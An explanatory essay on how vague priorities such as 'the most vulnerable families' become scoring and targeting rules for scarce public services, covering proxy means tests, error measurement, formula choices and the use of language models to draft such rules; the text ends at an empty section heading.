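# Language models and the drafting of targeting rules for scarce public services

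## How a stated priority becomes a list of recipients

Targeting means choosing who receives a benefit or service that is too scarce to reach everybody. Governments, charities and aid agencies target cash payments, food aid, housing places and visits by health workers. *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) defines targeting as any mechanism that identifies eligible people and screens out ineligible ones. An agency might test incomes, look for outward signs of poverty, serve a category such as the over-60s, or ask a village to name its poorest residents.

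Such schemes often start from a priority statement, an instruction in ordinary language about who should come first, such as "poor households with young children" or "the most vulnerable families". Officials, statisticians and caseworkers have traditionally turned this statement into a rule precise enough to sort real households. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do this too, and judging their work requires some understanding of the task.

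### From the words to the names

Suppose a district council has money for 200 monthly food grants, 1,000 households on its register, and a resolution that reads "help the most vulnerable families first". Turning that resolution into a list of names requires five choices.

The council has to decide who counts as vulnerable. The word could cover households that are poor today, households one bad harvest away from poverty, or households in which a grant would do the most good, and these are different people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, point out that homelessness services currently put the households at greatest risk first, while medical triage often favours the patients who stand to gain most. Settling on poverty does not end the matter. According to Slater and Farrington (2009), in *Targeting of Social Transfers*, the easiest way to reduce the number of poor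 people is to spend on those just under the poverty line, which may leave less for people far below it. Suppose the council picks households that consume less than the national poverty line. They are now the target group, and 200 of the 1,000 households belong to it. (Whether a widower living alone is a "family" also needs an answer. Say he is.)

Council clerks cannot see what a household consumes in a month, but they can see a thatched roof and ask about phones, disabilities and children under five. Each of these facts can serve as a proxy for consumption. Every proxy includes some comfortable households and misses some poor ones. For example, Devereux and colleagues note that a child benefit does nothing for poor families without children. Slater and Farrington think it unwise to rely on a single proxy across different contexts. They cite the assumption, frequently made in southern and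 eastern Africa, that a shortage of working adults identifies the poorest households.

When a rule uses several proxies, each needs a weight. Suppose a thatched roof earns four points, having no phone earns two, and each child under five earns one. An elderly couple with a thatched roof and no phone scores six, while a mother with three children under five, a tin roof and a phone scores three. If each child earns three points instead of one, the mother scores nine and overtakes the couple, although nothing about either household has changed. In a proxy means test (PMT), statisticians usually fit the weights to a survey that measured consumption. Without a survey, someone has to choose the weights by judgement. Point systems of this kind are common. Pokharel and colleagues describe a family of questionnaires, used in over a thousand North American communities, that converts homeless people's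 answers about housing history, health and social support into one score.

The council must also choose a cut-off. It could accept every household with at least six points, but then it would not know what the scheme will cost. Or it could go down the ranking until the 200 grants run out, but then a household's chances would depend on who else has registered. Coarse points also produce ties. If 170 households score above six and another 60 score exactly six, the last 30 grants go to half of the tied group, and the tie-break, such as date of registration or alphabetical order, becomes part of the targeting rule.

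Some households leave blanks on their forms. If a clerk enters a blank for the number of children as zero, the household gets no points for children it may well have. The council could instead fill in the district average, send someone to check, or reject the form, and each policy changes the list of recipients. Diane Coyle gives a British example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. When the pandemic stopped school exams, an algorithm produced the grades, and its designers omitted small classes because they contained too few observations. As a result, affluent private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading that hit many state schools in low-income areas.

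No change to the council's formula will reach households that never registered. Devereux and colleagues would count most eligible people who fail to enrol as wrongly excluded, since the cause is often poor information or a costly application procedure.

Real projects rarely make the choices in this order. Data scientists who cannot predict one measure of "healthcare need" may swap it for another that they can predict, so the data shape the definition. Guerdan (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, describes this as making do with the data at hand. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) argues more generally that turning a goal into a data science problem always subtly changes the goal.

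### Counting the mistakes

Suppose the finished rule selects 110 poor households and 90 that are not poor.

| | Poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Not selected | 90 | 710 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The exclusion error is the share of the target group that the rule leaves out, here 90 of 200, or 45%. The inclusion error is the share of those selected who are not in the target group, also 90 of 200, or 45%. The two are equal only because the council has exactly as many grants as poor households, so every grant to a household above the line means that one below it goes without.

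Somebody who wanted the scheme to look better could say, also correctly, that it wrongly serves just 11% of households that are not poor, since 90 is about 11% of 800. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows the denominator, and even careful documents sometimes misdescribe the denominator. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025), guidance for staff of the UN World Food Programme, describes one inclusion error as a proportion of the affected population, but its formula divides by the households that received assistance. In its worked example, 350 of 1,250 assisted households did not qualify, which is 28%. Dividing the same 350 by the whole population of 1,700 gives 21%, and dividing by the 700 households that did not qualify gives 50%.

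With errors of 45%, the rule missed nearly half the people it was meant to reach, but it did much better than chance. A lottery for the 200 grants would reach 40 poor households on average, so both errors would be 80%. WFP tells its country offices never to tolerate errors of 50% or more, reasoning that targeting would then be equivalent to random selection. That is true for both errors only where half the population is in need and the programme serves half. Where need is rarer and places are few, a rule can have errors above 50% and still do much better than a lottery.

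The percentages also count all mistakes equally, even though confusing a household at the 19th percentile of the income ranking with one at the 21st does little harm and confusing the 5th with the 60th is serious. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book (Grosh, Leite and colleagues 2022), repeats this old objection to yes-or-no error counts and observes that the counts remain surprisingly common. The two 45% figures also don't show whether it is worse to miss a poor household or to serve a comfortable one. People who think the first mistake is several times worse are giving it more weight, whether or not they write that weight down.

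The errors described so far are errors of design, because the rule itself ranked the wrong households. Staff can add errors of implementation by losing a form or giving in to pressure from a local politician. Devereux and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pension for everyone over 60. Even if delivered perfectly, the scheme would miss every poor person under 60. A language model that writes a rule can cause errors of design, which careful delivery will not remove.

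Many programmes lack the information needed to measure inclusion or exclusion errors. An agency that surveys only its own recipients can calculate inclusion errors but not exclusion errors, because the people it missed are not in the survey. And if the criterion is no more specific than "most vulnerable households", there is no agreed target group to count. Evaluators then compare the recipients with the poverty profile of the whole population, so in practice they supply a definition themselves.

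Now halve the budget. The council has 100 grants and, by some miracle, a perfect ranking. All 100 go to poor households, so the inclusion error is zero. The other 100 poor households get nothing, and the exclusion error is 50%. No rule could do better, because the exclusion error can never fall below

1 − (places ÷ size of the target group).

A ten-person example in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* shows how much measured targeting errors depend on the benchmark. Four of the ten people are poor, and the programme has two places, which go to the two least poor of the four. The scheme has an exclusion error of 50% and an inclusion error of zero when measured against the poverty line, but both errors are 100% when the same two recipients are compared with a target group of the poorest two.

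Agencies also differ on whether to count people left out for lack of money as an error. WFP classes vulnerable households that a funding cut removes from the plan as "excluded by design" and keeps them out of the error rate, though it asks for their number to be recorded for fundraising. Under that convention, the council's perfect ranking has an exclusion error of zero. Both conventions are defensible. WFP's separates the quality of the rule from the effect of the budget, but a reader who sees only its result could easily conclude that nobody in need went without.

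### Why the words stay vague

The council could have written "households below the poverty line." Resolutions are often less specific, partly for good reasons. Perhaps one councillor had pensioners in mind and another had large families, and "most vulnerable" got both votes. Coyle writes in her essay for Brookings, "Compromises work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions." Her example is emergency lending to businesses, where politicians can agree on criteria for a loan without deciding whether the aim is to save jobs or to get the money back. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* (2023) gives a similar account: policymakers leave controversial issues undefined because they need agreement, and implementers then have to make sense of the text.

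Vague priorities also let people with local knowledge decide how to apply them. *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation*, by Coleman, Billings and colleagues, draws on the political scientist Richard Matland, who distinguished unclear goals from unclear means and held that ambiguity is not necessarily a flaw. The paper examines an English health programme that encouraged local areas to develop their own models of care on the principle that "one size will not fit all". Caseworkers have a comparable freedom. Point scores often inform their decisions without settling them, and a caseworker who has met the family knows things that questionnaires don't cover.

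The drawback of vague wording is that it postpones a dispute and moves it elsewhere. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered states to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed", and Southern states used the phrase to justify resistance. *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World* reports that in many of them little integration happened before the late 1960s. *Political Implementation* quotes a reading of Matland in which the strength of local coalitions shapes the outcome when goals are both vague and disputed.

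A scoring rule cannot be as vague as a stated priority. It has to give a child under five a specific number of points, such as one or three. Whoever writes down that number decides a question the councillors may have deliberately left open, and can easily do so without noticing.

### Three jobs for a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and can write prose or working code when given instructions in ordinary language. The council could use one in three ways, which differ in who makes the five choices and whether anyone can inspect them.

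The council could ask the model to write the rule. The council supplies the resolution and a list of the facts on its registration form, and the model returns proxies, weights and perhaps a policy for blank answers. Once the council adopts this formula, it applies to every household and stays fixed unless officials change it, for example by adjusting a weight. Officials can also read it, publish it or test it on old survey data (a back-test). *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated system built on this principle with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that gives pregnant women and new mothers health information by phone. A user types a priority, and the model writes a reward function, a formula for how much a good outcome counts for each kind of person. A separate algorithm then allocates the health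 workers' calls. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) applies the idea to schemes in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

Governments have begun to use language models to draft regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica, citing a staff member, reported that the US Department of Transportation had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) adds that the Treasury has reported a tool for finding regulations to rescind and drafting regulatory documents. Neither example involves rules for ranking applicants, but governments could easily extend the practice to them.

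Alternatively, the council could skip the formula and give the model the applicants' files. Pokharel and colleagues tested this use on homelessness records. The model receives the details of two households and chooses which should get the scarcer, more intensive form of housing support. A standard algorithm then combines many such judgments into a ranking. 1,000 households would form 499,500 possible pairs, so the method compares only a sample. All five choices still occur, but inside the model's handling of each file, so nobody can look up how much weight a thatched roof received, and that weight may change from one comparison to the next.

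The remaining use begins after a legislature has fixed the income limits, household definitions and exceptions, and an agency wants software that applies them. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, documents experiments in which models translated the eligibility rules of two US programmes, SNAP (food assistance) and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), into summaries and code. The experiments covered seven states, according to the Digital Government Hub. A programmer can check such code against the written policy, but no such text exists for "the most vulnerable families", so a drafted rule can run without errors and still favour people the council did not intend.

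Some systems use a model both to propose rules and to apply them. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the prompts ask a model to suggest prioritisation rules and then to choose an action under the selected rule. Unlike direct scoring, this produces a written rule, but the rule is in words, and the model interprets them again at every decision.

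## What the form of a rule decides before any data are seen

A drafter who has picked the facts that count still has to choose the arithmetic that combines them, and the arithmetic alone can change who gets a place. Take the instruction "prioritise low-income and older people". Let *low* be 1 for a person with a low income and 0 for anyone else, and let *old* be 1 for a person over 65 and 0 for anyone else. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, give two formulas that both fit an instruction of this form:

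priority = low × old

priority = low + old

Verma and colleagues, like Behari and colleagues before them, study reward functions that language models write for simulated health programmes. Suppose a function scores poverty and old age as 1 or 0 each. Their product is 1 for people who are both poor and old, and 0 for everyone else. Their sum is 1 for people who are only poor or only old, and 2 for people who are both. The algorithm that allocates the calls also factors in how much each one would help, so a higher number makes a call more likely without guaranteeing one. But a person whose number is zero adds nothing to the total that the algorithm maximises, and the product gives a destitute 40-year-old a zero.

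### Both, or either

Suppose a clinic has 100 places and 1,000 people on its list. Of these, 60 are poor and old, 240 are only poor, 140 are only old, and 560 are neither. The clinic ranks people by the formula and draws lots among ties. A third reading of the instruction is also possible, in which belonging to either group earns priority and belonging to both earns nothing extra. The chances of a place are then:

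| Formula | Poor and old (60) | Only poor (240) | Only old (140) | Neither (560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 100% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Sum | 100% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Either, counted once | 23% | 23% | 23% | 0% |

Under the product, the clinic serves the 60 people who meet both criteria and then has no basis for choosing among the other 940, so a poor young person has the same chance as a rich young person. With only 50 places, the product and the sum would give identical results, because both would fill every place from the same 60 people. A clinic that tested the two formulas in a year with so few places could easily conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter.

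Economists who measure poverty have long faced the same choice. *Counting Approaches* explains that a "union" definition counts people as poor if they have at least one deprivation, such as bad housing or no schooling, while an "intersection" definition requires all of them. Practitioners have rarely used intersection. If ten indicators were each true of half the population and unrelated to one another, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) proposed a method that falls between the two by setting the number of deprivations a person must have. Priority statements that join a long list of conditions with "and" also need such a number but rarely include one.

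A similar problem arises when facts are graded on a scale. Suppose three applicants have scores from 0 to 10 for financial hardship and for ill health: Ann has 10 and 1, Ben has 7 and 3, and Carla has 4 and 4. Adding the scores puts Ann first with 11. Multiplying them puts Ben first with 21. Ranking people by the lower of their two scores puts Carla first with 4. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) classifies such formulas by how far one factor can make up for another. In a sum, a higher score on one factor offsets a lower score on another at a fixed rate. In a geometric mean, which ranks people exactly as the product does, each further drop in one score takes a larger rise in the other to offset it. In a minimum, a higher score can't offset a lower one at all. Point systems usually add scores, so a drafter who follows that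 habit puts Ann first, probably without considering the formulas that would favor Ben or Carla.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011) advises against treating the weights in a summed index as measures of importance. If 95% of applicants are poor, ten points for poverty barely affect the ranking, while two points for age could decide most of the places.

### Ranks and shares

A priority statement may also list several groups in order. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of turning such a list into an allocation. Strict ranking serves the top group completely before it moves to the next. A person's chance of a place is:

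- 1, if there are enough places for the person's group and every group above it;
- (places − people in higher groups) ÷ size of the group, if the places run out within the group;
- 0, if they run out before reaching the group.

With weighted shares, every group receives part of the supply at once:

chance = (group's weight ÷ sum of all weights) × places ÷ size of the group,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a housing charity has 100 flats and three groups of applicants: 80 families, 100 pensioners and 100 single adults of working age, in that order of priority. The weights are 50, 30 and 20. The following year the charity has only 50 flats.

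| | Families (80) | Pensioners (100) | Single adults (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, 100 flats | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Weighted shares, 100 flats | 62.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Strict ranking, 50 flats | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted shares, 50 flats | 31.25% | 15% | 10% |

Families are as likely to get a flat under strict ranking with 50 flats as under weighted shares with 100. Cutting the supply from 100 flats to 50 halves pensioners' chances under weighted shares and leaves them with no chance under strict ranking.

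The word "weight" can mislead here. If a drafter treats 50, 30 and 20 as points and sorts applicants by score, every family comes before every pensioner, which is strict ranking. Points of 50, 49 and 48 would produce the same list. An official who asked for "a weight of 50% on families" could therefore receive either allocation, and the numbers in the rule would look right in both cases.

An applicant's chance also depends on group sizes. If ten more families apply for the 100 flats, strict ranking still houses every family, but each pensioner's chance falls from 20% to 10%. Weighted shares reserve a set number of flats for each group, so the pensioners' chance stays at 30% and the families' chance drops to about 56%. With 400 families, each would have a 12.5% chance, lower than a single adult's 20%, even though families have the largest weight.

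Moon and Guha then ask what happens to groups the ranking does not mention. If refugees are more common among families than among single adults, for example, a rule that puts families first will favour refugees, even if it treats everyone within each category alike, as the paper assumes. Moon and Guha measure the gap between refugees and others as a difference in percentage points and as a ratio. Under strict ranking, the difference changes steadily with the budget, but the ratio can become arbitrarily large as places grow scarce. In their illustration, one subgroup has a 40% chance of a place and another has 1%. Adding one percentage point to both leaves the difference at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20. Weighted shares keep the ratio almost constant until one category has enough places for all its members.

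The result is correct, but the ratio has a limit in any given population. Once there are only enough places for part of the top category, cutting places further reduces both subgroups' chances by the same proportion, so the ratio does not change. If half of all refugees and 5% of other applicants belong to families, refugees are ten times as likely as other applicants to get a place, whether there are 400 places or four. Extreme ratios therefore occur only when one subgroup is almost absent from the top category.

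The effect in the paper's example is mild. Moon and Guha use October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city and suppose that 5% of shelter residents can get permanent housing. If families go first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others receive a place, which they report as a 26% advantage. Arbitrarily chosen weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults reduce the advantage to 13%. They also assume fixed weights, a single round of allocation, and no transfer of unused places between categories. In practice, agencies often transfer unused places, and several allocation systems may apply to the same family.

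A follow-up paper, *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026), replaces categories with a continuous score. It assumes two groups whose true risk follows bell curves of equal width, with one group's average higher by Δ. The score reflects true risk with accuracy ρ, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect). When the cut-off *t* is high, the ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows in proportion to exp(*t* × ρ × Δ), so scarcity and accuracy strengthen each other's effect. In the paper's simulation with a gap of half a standard deviation, selecting 5% of people with a perfect score takes in 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the other. With places for half the population, the same curves would give about 60% and 40%.

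Moon and colleagues found similar patterns when they added noise to risk scores from Toronto child welfare cases and US breast cancer records. This suggests that real score distributions behave much like the formula, though nobody deployed a more accurate system to see what would happen. The growing ratio may not be a fault. If the score measures need, greater accuracy benefits the group with more need, and a lottery would equalise the groups by passing over many of the people the programme is meant to reach. Moon and colleagues accept that the harm or benefit depends on what the agency is handing out and to whom. They propose that agencies consider bands, which give everyone above a certain score the same priority and choose among them by lot. Bands would narrow the ratio but ignore real differences in risk, a trade-off the researchers regard as a choice for policymakers.

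### How likely must need be?

Scores are rarely certain. Suppose a household has probability *p* of being in need, and let the cost ratio *r* say how many times worse it is to miss a household in need than to serve one that is not. Count the cost of serving a household that is not in need as 1. Then:

- serving the household has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1;
- leaving it out has an expected cost of *p* × *r*.

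Serving is better when *pr* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*).

If missing a household in need is five times worse than serving one that is not, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, so the agency should serve many households that are probably not in need. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

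The ratio is a judgment that data cannot supply. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, which derives the same threshold from the gain and loss of treating a patient, describes the ratio as typically subjective and expected to differ between clinicians and between patients. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, had to pick one for donated kidneys in the United States, where nearly 30% of those recovered from deceased donors never reach a patient. Their system recommends whether to offer a kidney down the normal waiting list or depart from the order in the hope of placing it before it spoils. They treat an unnecessary departure as half as bad as risking the kidney, so *r* is 0.5, and the kidney stays in the normal sequence only if the chance that a patient will accept it within 100 offers is at least two-thirds. Someone who cared more about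 keeping to the order would set a lower threshold.

The formula needs a probability, and a total of six points on a form is not a probability. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the condition as calibration, meaning that about 20% of households with a score of 20% should be in need. Pollack and colleagues also allow for uncertainty. Their system recommends an action only when the entire 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold, and it passes the remaining 6.5% of kidneys on for further review.

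An agency may end up with a ratio without ever discussing costs. Flores and colleagues show that judging a rule by its accuracy, the share of decisions it gets right, amounts to setting *r* at 1. Accuracy was the most common measure in papers at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they reviewed. The phrase "the most vulnerable families" specifies no costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises that withhold one or both costs and ask the model to recognise what is missing. In the version that gives both, a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 500, so the threshold is again 1/6. A model given no ratio may still make decisions that imply one, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) estimates these ratios for emergency triage.

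For the district council with exactly 200 grants, however, the ratio does not affect the ranking. The expected benefit of serving a household, *pr* − (1 − *p*), rises with *p* whatever the value of *r*, so the council should rank households by probability and stop after the 200th, whether it thinks a miss is twice as bad or 20 times as bad. Flores and colleagues make the same distinction between independent decisions and decisions linked by a fixed quota, such as a hospital's intensive-care beds.

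The ratio matters when the budget can change. Suppose 90 households have a probability above 50%, the 200th household on the list has 30%, and 350 households are above 17%. A council that sets *r* at 5 has grounds to ask for 150 more grants. If it sets *r* at 1, it should use only 90 grants and spend the rest of the money elsewhere. If the council freely chose a budget of 200 grants, it acted as though a miss were about 2.3 times as bad as a wasted grant.

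The ratio can also change the order of households if it differs between them. Suppose the council considers it five times worse to miss a family with a baby, but only twice as bad to miss a single adult. A family with a 40% chance of being in need then comes ahead of an adult with a 50% chance. The ratios now act as another set of priority weights, which somebody also has to choose.

### Need and gain

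Even a perfect estimate of each person's probability of need would not settle whether need should decide who gets the service. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political philosopher Jon Elster to distinguish three principles. An institution can choose the people who are worst off beforehand, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who will improve most. Suppose a place on a programme would raise one person's welfare from 10 to 20, another's from 30 to 60 and a third's from 70 to 80. Each principle would pick a different person. Das contrasts homelessness services with medical triage, and also gives the example of selective public schools, which may admit the pupils who will do best afterwards even if the school adds little.

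Das does not think any of the three principles is right everywhere. Organ programmes commonly put sicker patients first, although transplanting healthier ones earlier might produce better results overall. He thinks this is because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also finds strong moral reasons to favour need in some fields, and adds that need is much easier to estimate.

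Gain is the difference a grant makes to a household. It is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same household both with and without the grant, so a credible estimate usually takes a randomised trial. Agencies can often predict need, which is what would happen without the grant, from records that predate the programme. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared need and gain using data from five trials, including capital grants to very poor Indian families and small classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in gain unexplained.

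When Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, choosing people by estimated gain did substantially better than choosing them by risk. This was usually true even for a policymaker who gives more weight to the worst off. No real agency has outcomes in advance, and the information available in most of the trials was too limited to predict gains accurately. Choosing by need is therefore a reasonable default for many agencies, though new data could change that. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines the same trade-off for cash transfers in Kenya.

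A finished ranking does not reveal which principle its drafter followed. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) model a household's place in the ranking as its gain multiplied by a welfare weight, the value placed on each unit of that household's gain. A rule that puts poor households first may give them more weight, or it may weight all households equally and the poor gain more. It may even give rich households more weight. If a grant is worth 30 to a poor household and 10 to a rich one, the poor household comes first even when the rich one has twice the weight.

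They applied the model to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme. PROGRESA was more likely to select indigenous households, but those households also benefited so much more that their selection did not imply giving their welfare extra weight, and may have implied giving it less. The best ranking also depended on the benefit being considered. A policymaker interested only in schooling should have put richer households first, while one interested only in consumption should have favoured indigenous households. An official who sees poor families at the top of a drafted rule therefore cannot tell whether the drafter shared the official's reasons for putting them there, and any difference in their reasons will become apparent when the programme changes what it offers.

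Algebra cannot establish how often drafters, human or machine, choose a formula that the people giving the instruction would reject. That depends largely on the population. In a district where nearly all the old people are poor and nearly all the poor people are old, the product and the sum would select almost the same people.

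## Tests of proxy means tests on household surveys

The council guessed its points for thatched roofs and missing phones, but a PMT's points come from data. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use PMTs to target social programmes, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Researchers have tested many of the formulas on households whose consumption had been measured in a survey, and the results give a fair idea of how well observable facts can identify poor people.

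### From a survey to a score

A PMT starts with a survey of a few thousand households. Interviewers record what each household consumes, along with facts that are easier to observe, such as its roof, toilet, cooking fuel and number of children. Statisticians then fit a regression, usually of this form:

log of consumption per person = constant + (weight 1 × proxy 1) + (weight 2 × proxy 2) + … + error

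The regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because it predicts the logarithm of consumption, each proxy multiplies the predicted consumption. Suppose the prediction for a household with a tin roof, a phone and no small children is $100 per person a month. A thatched roof multiplies this by 0.78, having no phone by 0.82, and each child under five by 0.9. The prediction is then $64 for the elderly couple with a thatched roof and no phone, and $73 for the mother of three with a tin roof and a phone.

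The agency then sets the cut-off, either at the poverty line or at a fixed share of households. Finally, enumerators visit households whose consumption nobody has measured, ask only about the proxies, and calculate the scores. A visit typically takes about 20 minutes.

Statisticians still have to judge which proxies to include. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) collected the proxies from PMTs in use and dropped those that would be hard to verify, including total income, food insecurity and the age of the house. It also dropped ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste, which some governments have used, because they raise ethical and political problems. The remaining proxies can be crude. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017) reports that people in Zambia had taken broken televisions and fridges from rubbish tips as ornaments and, according to their neighbours,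 lost points for owning them.

### Why the poorest look better off than they are

The usual measure of a PMT's fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption between households that the proxies account for. It is typically about 0.5. At that value, a household whose consumption is two standard deviations below the mean, among the poorest 2% or so, has a predicted consumption only one standard deviation below the mean, on average. About 16% of households actually consume that little or less.

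To see why, write a household's actual log consumption as *y*, the prediction as *p* and the error as *e*, so that *y* = *p* + *e*. Least squares leaves *p* and *e* uncorrelated. The covariance of *y* and *p* is therefore just the variance of *p*, and the line that gives the average prediction for each level of actual consumption has the slope

Cov(*y*, *p*) ÷ Var(*y*) = Var(*p*) ÷ Var(*y*) = R-squared.

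On average, the test places a household at distance *d* from the mean at distance R-squared × *d* instead. (This is exact for bell curves and approximate otherwise.) This shrinkage makes poor households look richer than they are and rich households look poorer. A destitute household usually has several problems at once, and the form records only some of them. It may record a thatched roof but not a failed harvest.

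Shrinkage alone leaves the order of households unchanged. If every prediction moved halfway to the mean, the poorest household would still come first. The ranking goes wrong because predictions also scatter, so two equally poor households can get very different scores. Shrinkage causes errors when an agency compares the predictions with a fixed poverty line. If actual and predicted values both follow bell curves and the R-squared is 0.5, only about 12% of predictions fall below a line that 20% of households are actually below.

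### Nine African surveys

Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, measured the consequences in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. They took a World Bank-supported household survey from each country, with between 2,650 and 10,265 households, and fitted a "Basic PMT" modelled on those in use. Its R-squared averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.32 in Ethiopia to 0.64 in Burkina Faso. They then compared each household's prediction with its recorded consumption, for two target groups and both kinds of cut-off. The averages, weighted by population, were:

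| Target group | Cut-off | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 20% | Fixed poverty line | 81% | 48% |
| Poorest 20% | Lowest-scoring 20% | 51% | 51% |
| Poorest 40% | Fixed poverty line | 36% | 31% |
| Poorest 40% | Lowest-scoring 40% | 32% | 32% |

Shrinkage explains much of the 81%. The PMTs overestimated the consumption of each country's poorest fifth by 50% to 100% on average. With the line set at the poorest fifth, the PMT classed only 8% of people as poor, so it was bound to miss most of the target group. In Mali it classed only one household as poor, and that household was not poor.

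The 51% figure is a better guide for a programme with a fixed number of places, like the council's 200 grants. The PMT reaches about two and a half times as many of the poorest fifth as a lottery would, but misses half of them.

Brown and colleagues tried to improve the results by fitting a quantile regression, which describes households near the poverty line instead of the average household. Against the fixed line, this cut the exclusion error from 81% to 19% and raised the inclusion error from 48% to 62%, but most of the change came from accepting far more people. When each method selected its lowest-scoring fifth, both methods had errors of 51%. Nearly doubling the number of proxies lowered that figure to 46%. Adding data on food shortages and recent shocks such as drought, for the countries that had them, made almost no further difference.

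Some of the apparent errors may come from the survey, since a household's consumption can be unusually low in the month it is surveyed. For five countries with repeated surveys, Brown and colleagues averaged each household's consumption over time and repeated the test. With a fixed share of 20%, the error fell in two countries and rose in three, so temporarily low consumption does not seem to explain much of the error.

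They also simulated cash payments. Each country's budget was just large enough to lift everyone in the poorest fifth to the poverty line if the government had known exactly how much each person needed. Equal payments to everyone the Basic PMT classed as poor reduced the poverty rate from 20% to about 16%. Sharing the same budget among the whole population reduced it to about 17%, and so did a simple scorecard that paid for children, the elderly, widows, orphans and disabled people. The scorecard's result is encouraging for anyone hoping to write a rule by hand, because its weights were not fitted to consumption data. But the scorecard spread the money thinly over a large part of the population, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a scorecard would choose 200 households out of 1,000.

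### Smaller programmes, larger errors

The Australian government's aid agency commissioned a similar test, *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde 2011), which applied PMT formulas to survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The formulas' R-squared ranged from 0.37 to 0.57. The test always selected as many households as there were in the target group, so the inclusion and exclusion error rates are equal.

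| Share of population served | Errors in the four countries | Errors of a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64–75% | 95% |
| 10% | 57–71% | 90% |
| 20% | 44–55% | 80% |
| 30% | 35–43% | 70% |
| 40% | 27–38% | 60% |

Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias found much the same in six countries, with errors of around 60% at 10% coverage and 50% at 20%. Errors grow as coverage shrinks because there are few very poor households and many moderately poor ones, so a little noise in the scores brings in many of the moderately poor. Even with no fault in the formula, perfect bell curves and an R-squared of 0.5 would produce an error of about 43% at 20% coverage and 53% at 10%.

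At 10% coverage, the four formulas reached between 29% and 43% of the poorest tenth, whereas a lottery would reach 10%. Kidd and colleagues, who favour universal benefits, therefore go too far when they think it reasonable to call the PMT a lottery. PMTs improve most on random selection in small programmes, even though their errors look worst there.

Many of the mistakes also involve households close to the cutoff. In Rwanda, 75% of the households that a PMT placed in the poorest fifth were in the poorest two-fifths. Kidd and colleagues reply that the same rule left out 63% of the poorest two-fifths. That figure is correct, but there were places for only 20% of households, so even a perfect ranking would have left out half of that group.

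More seriously, they warn that researchers usually test a PMT on the survey that supplied its weights, and a formula does better on the households it was fitted to than on new ones. Most of the percentages above come from such tests, so the true rates of design error are probably somewhat higher.

A similar total can also hide large differences in who gets the money. Kidd and Wylde changed one modelling choice at a time and counted the households in the target group whose selection changed:

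- In Bangladesh, counting a child as half an adult when calculating consumption per person changed the result for more than 16%.
- In Indonesia, adding a few more assets or living conditions to the formula changed it for 11% to 13%.
- In Sri Lanka, treating blanks about land as missing instead of zero changed it for about 20% at 10% coverage.

The overall errors barely changed. In Sri Lanka, missing values were so common that only 344 households had complete data, compared with 5,619 when the analysts filled the gaps with zeros. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) notes that studies of proxy means tests rarely discuss missing data properly.

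### Wrong answers, missing households and old data

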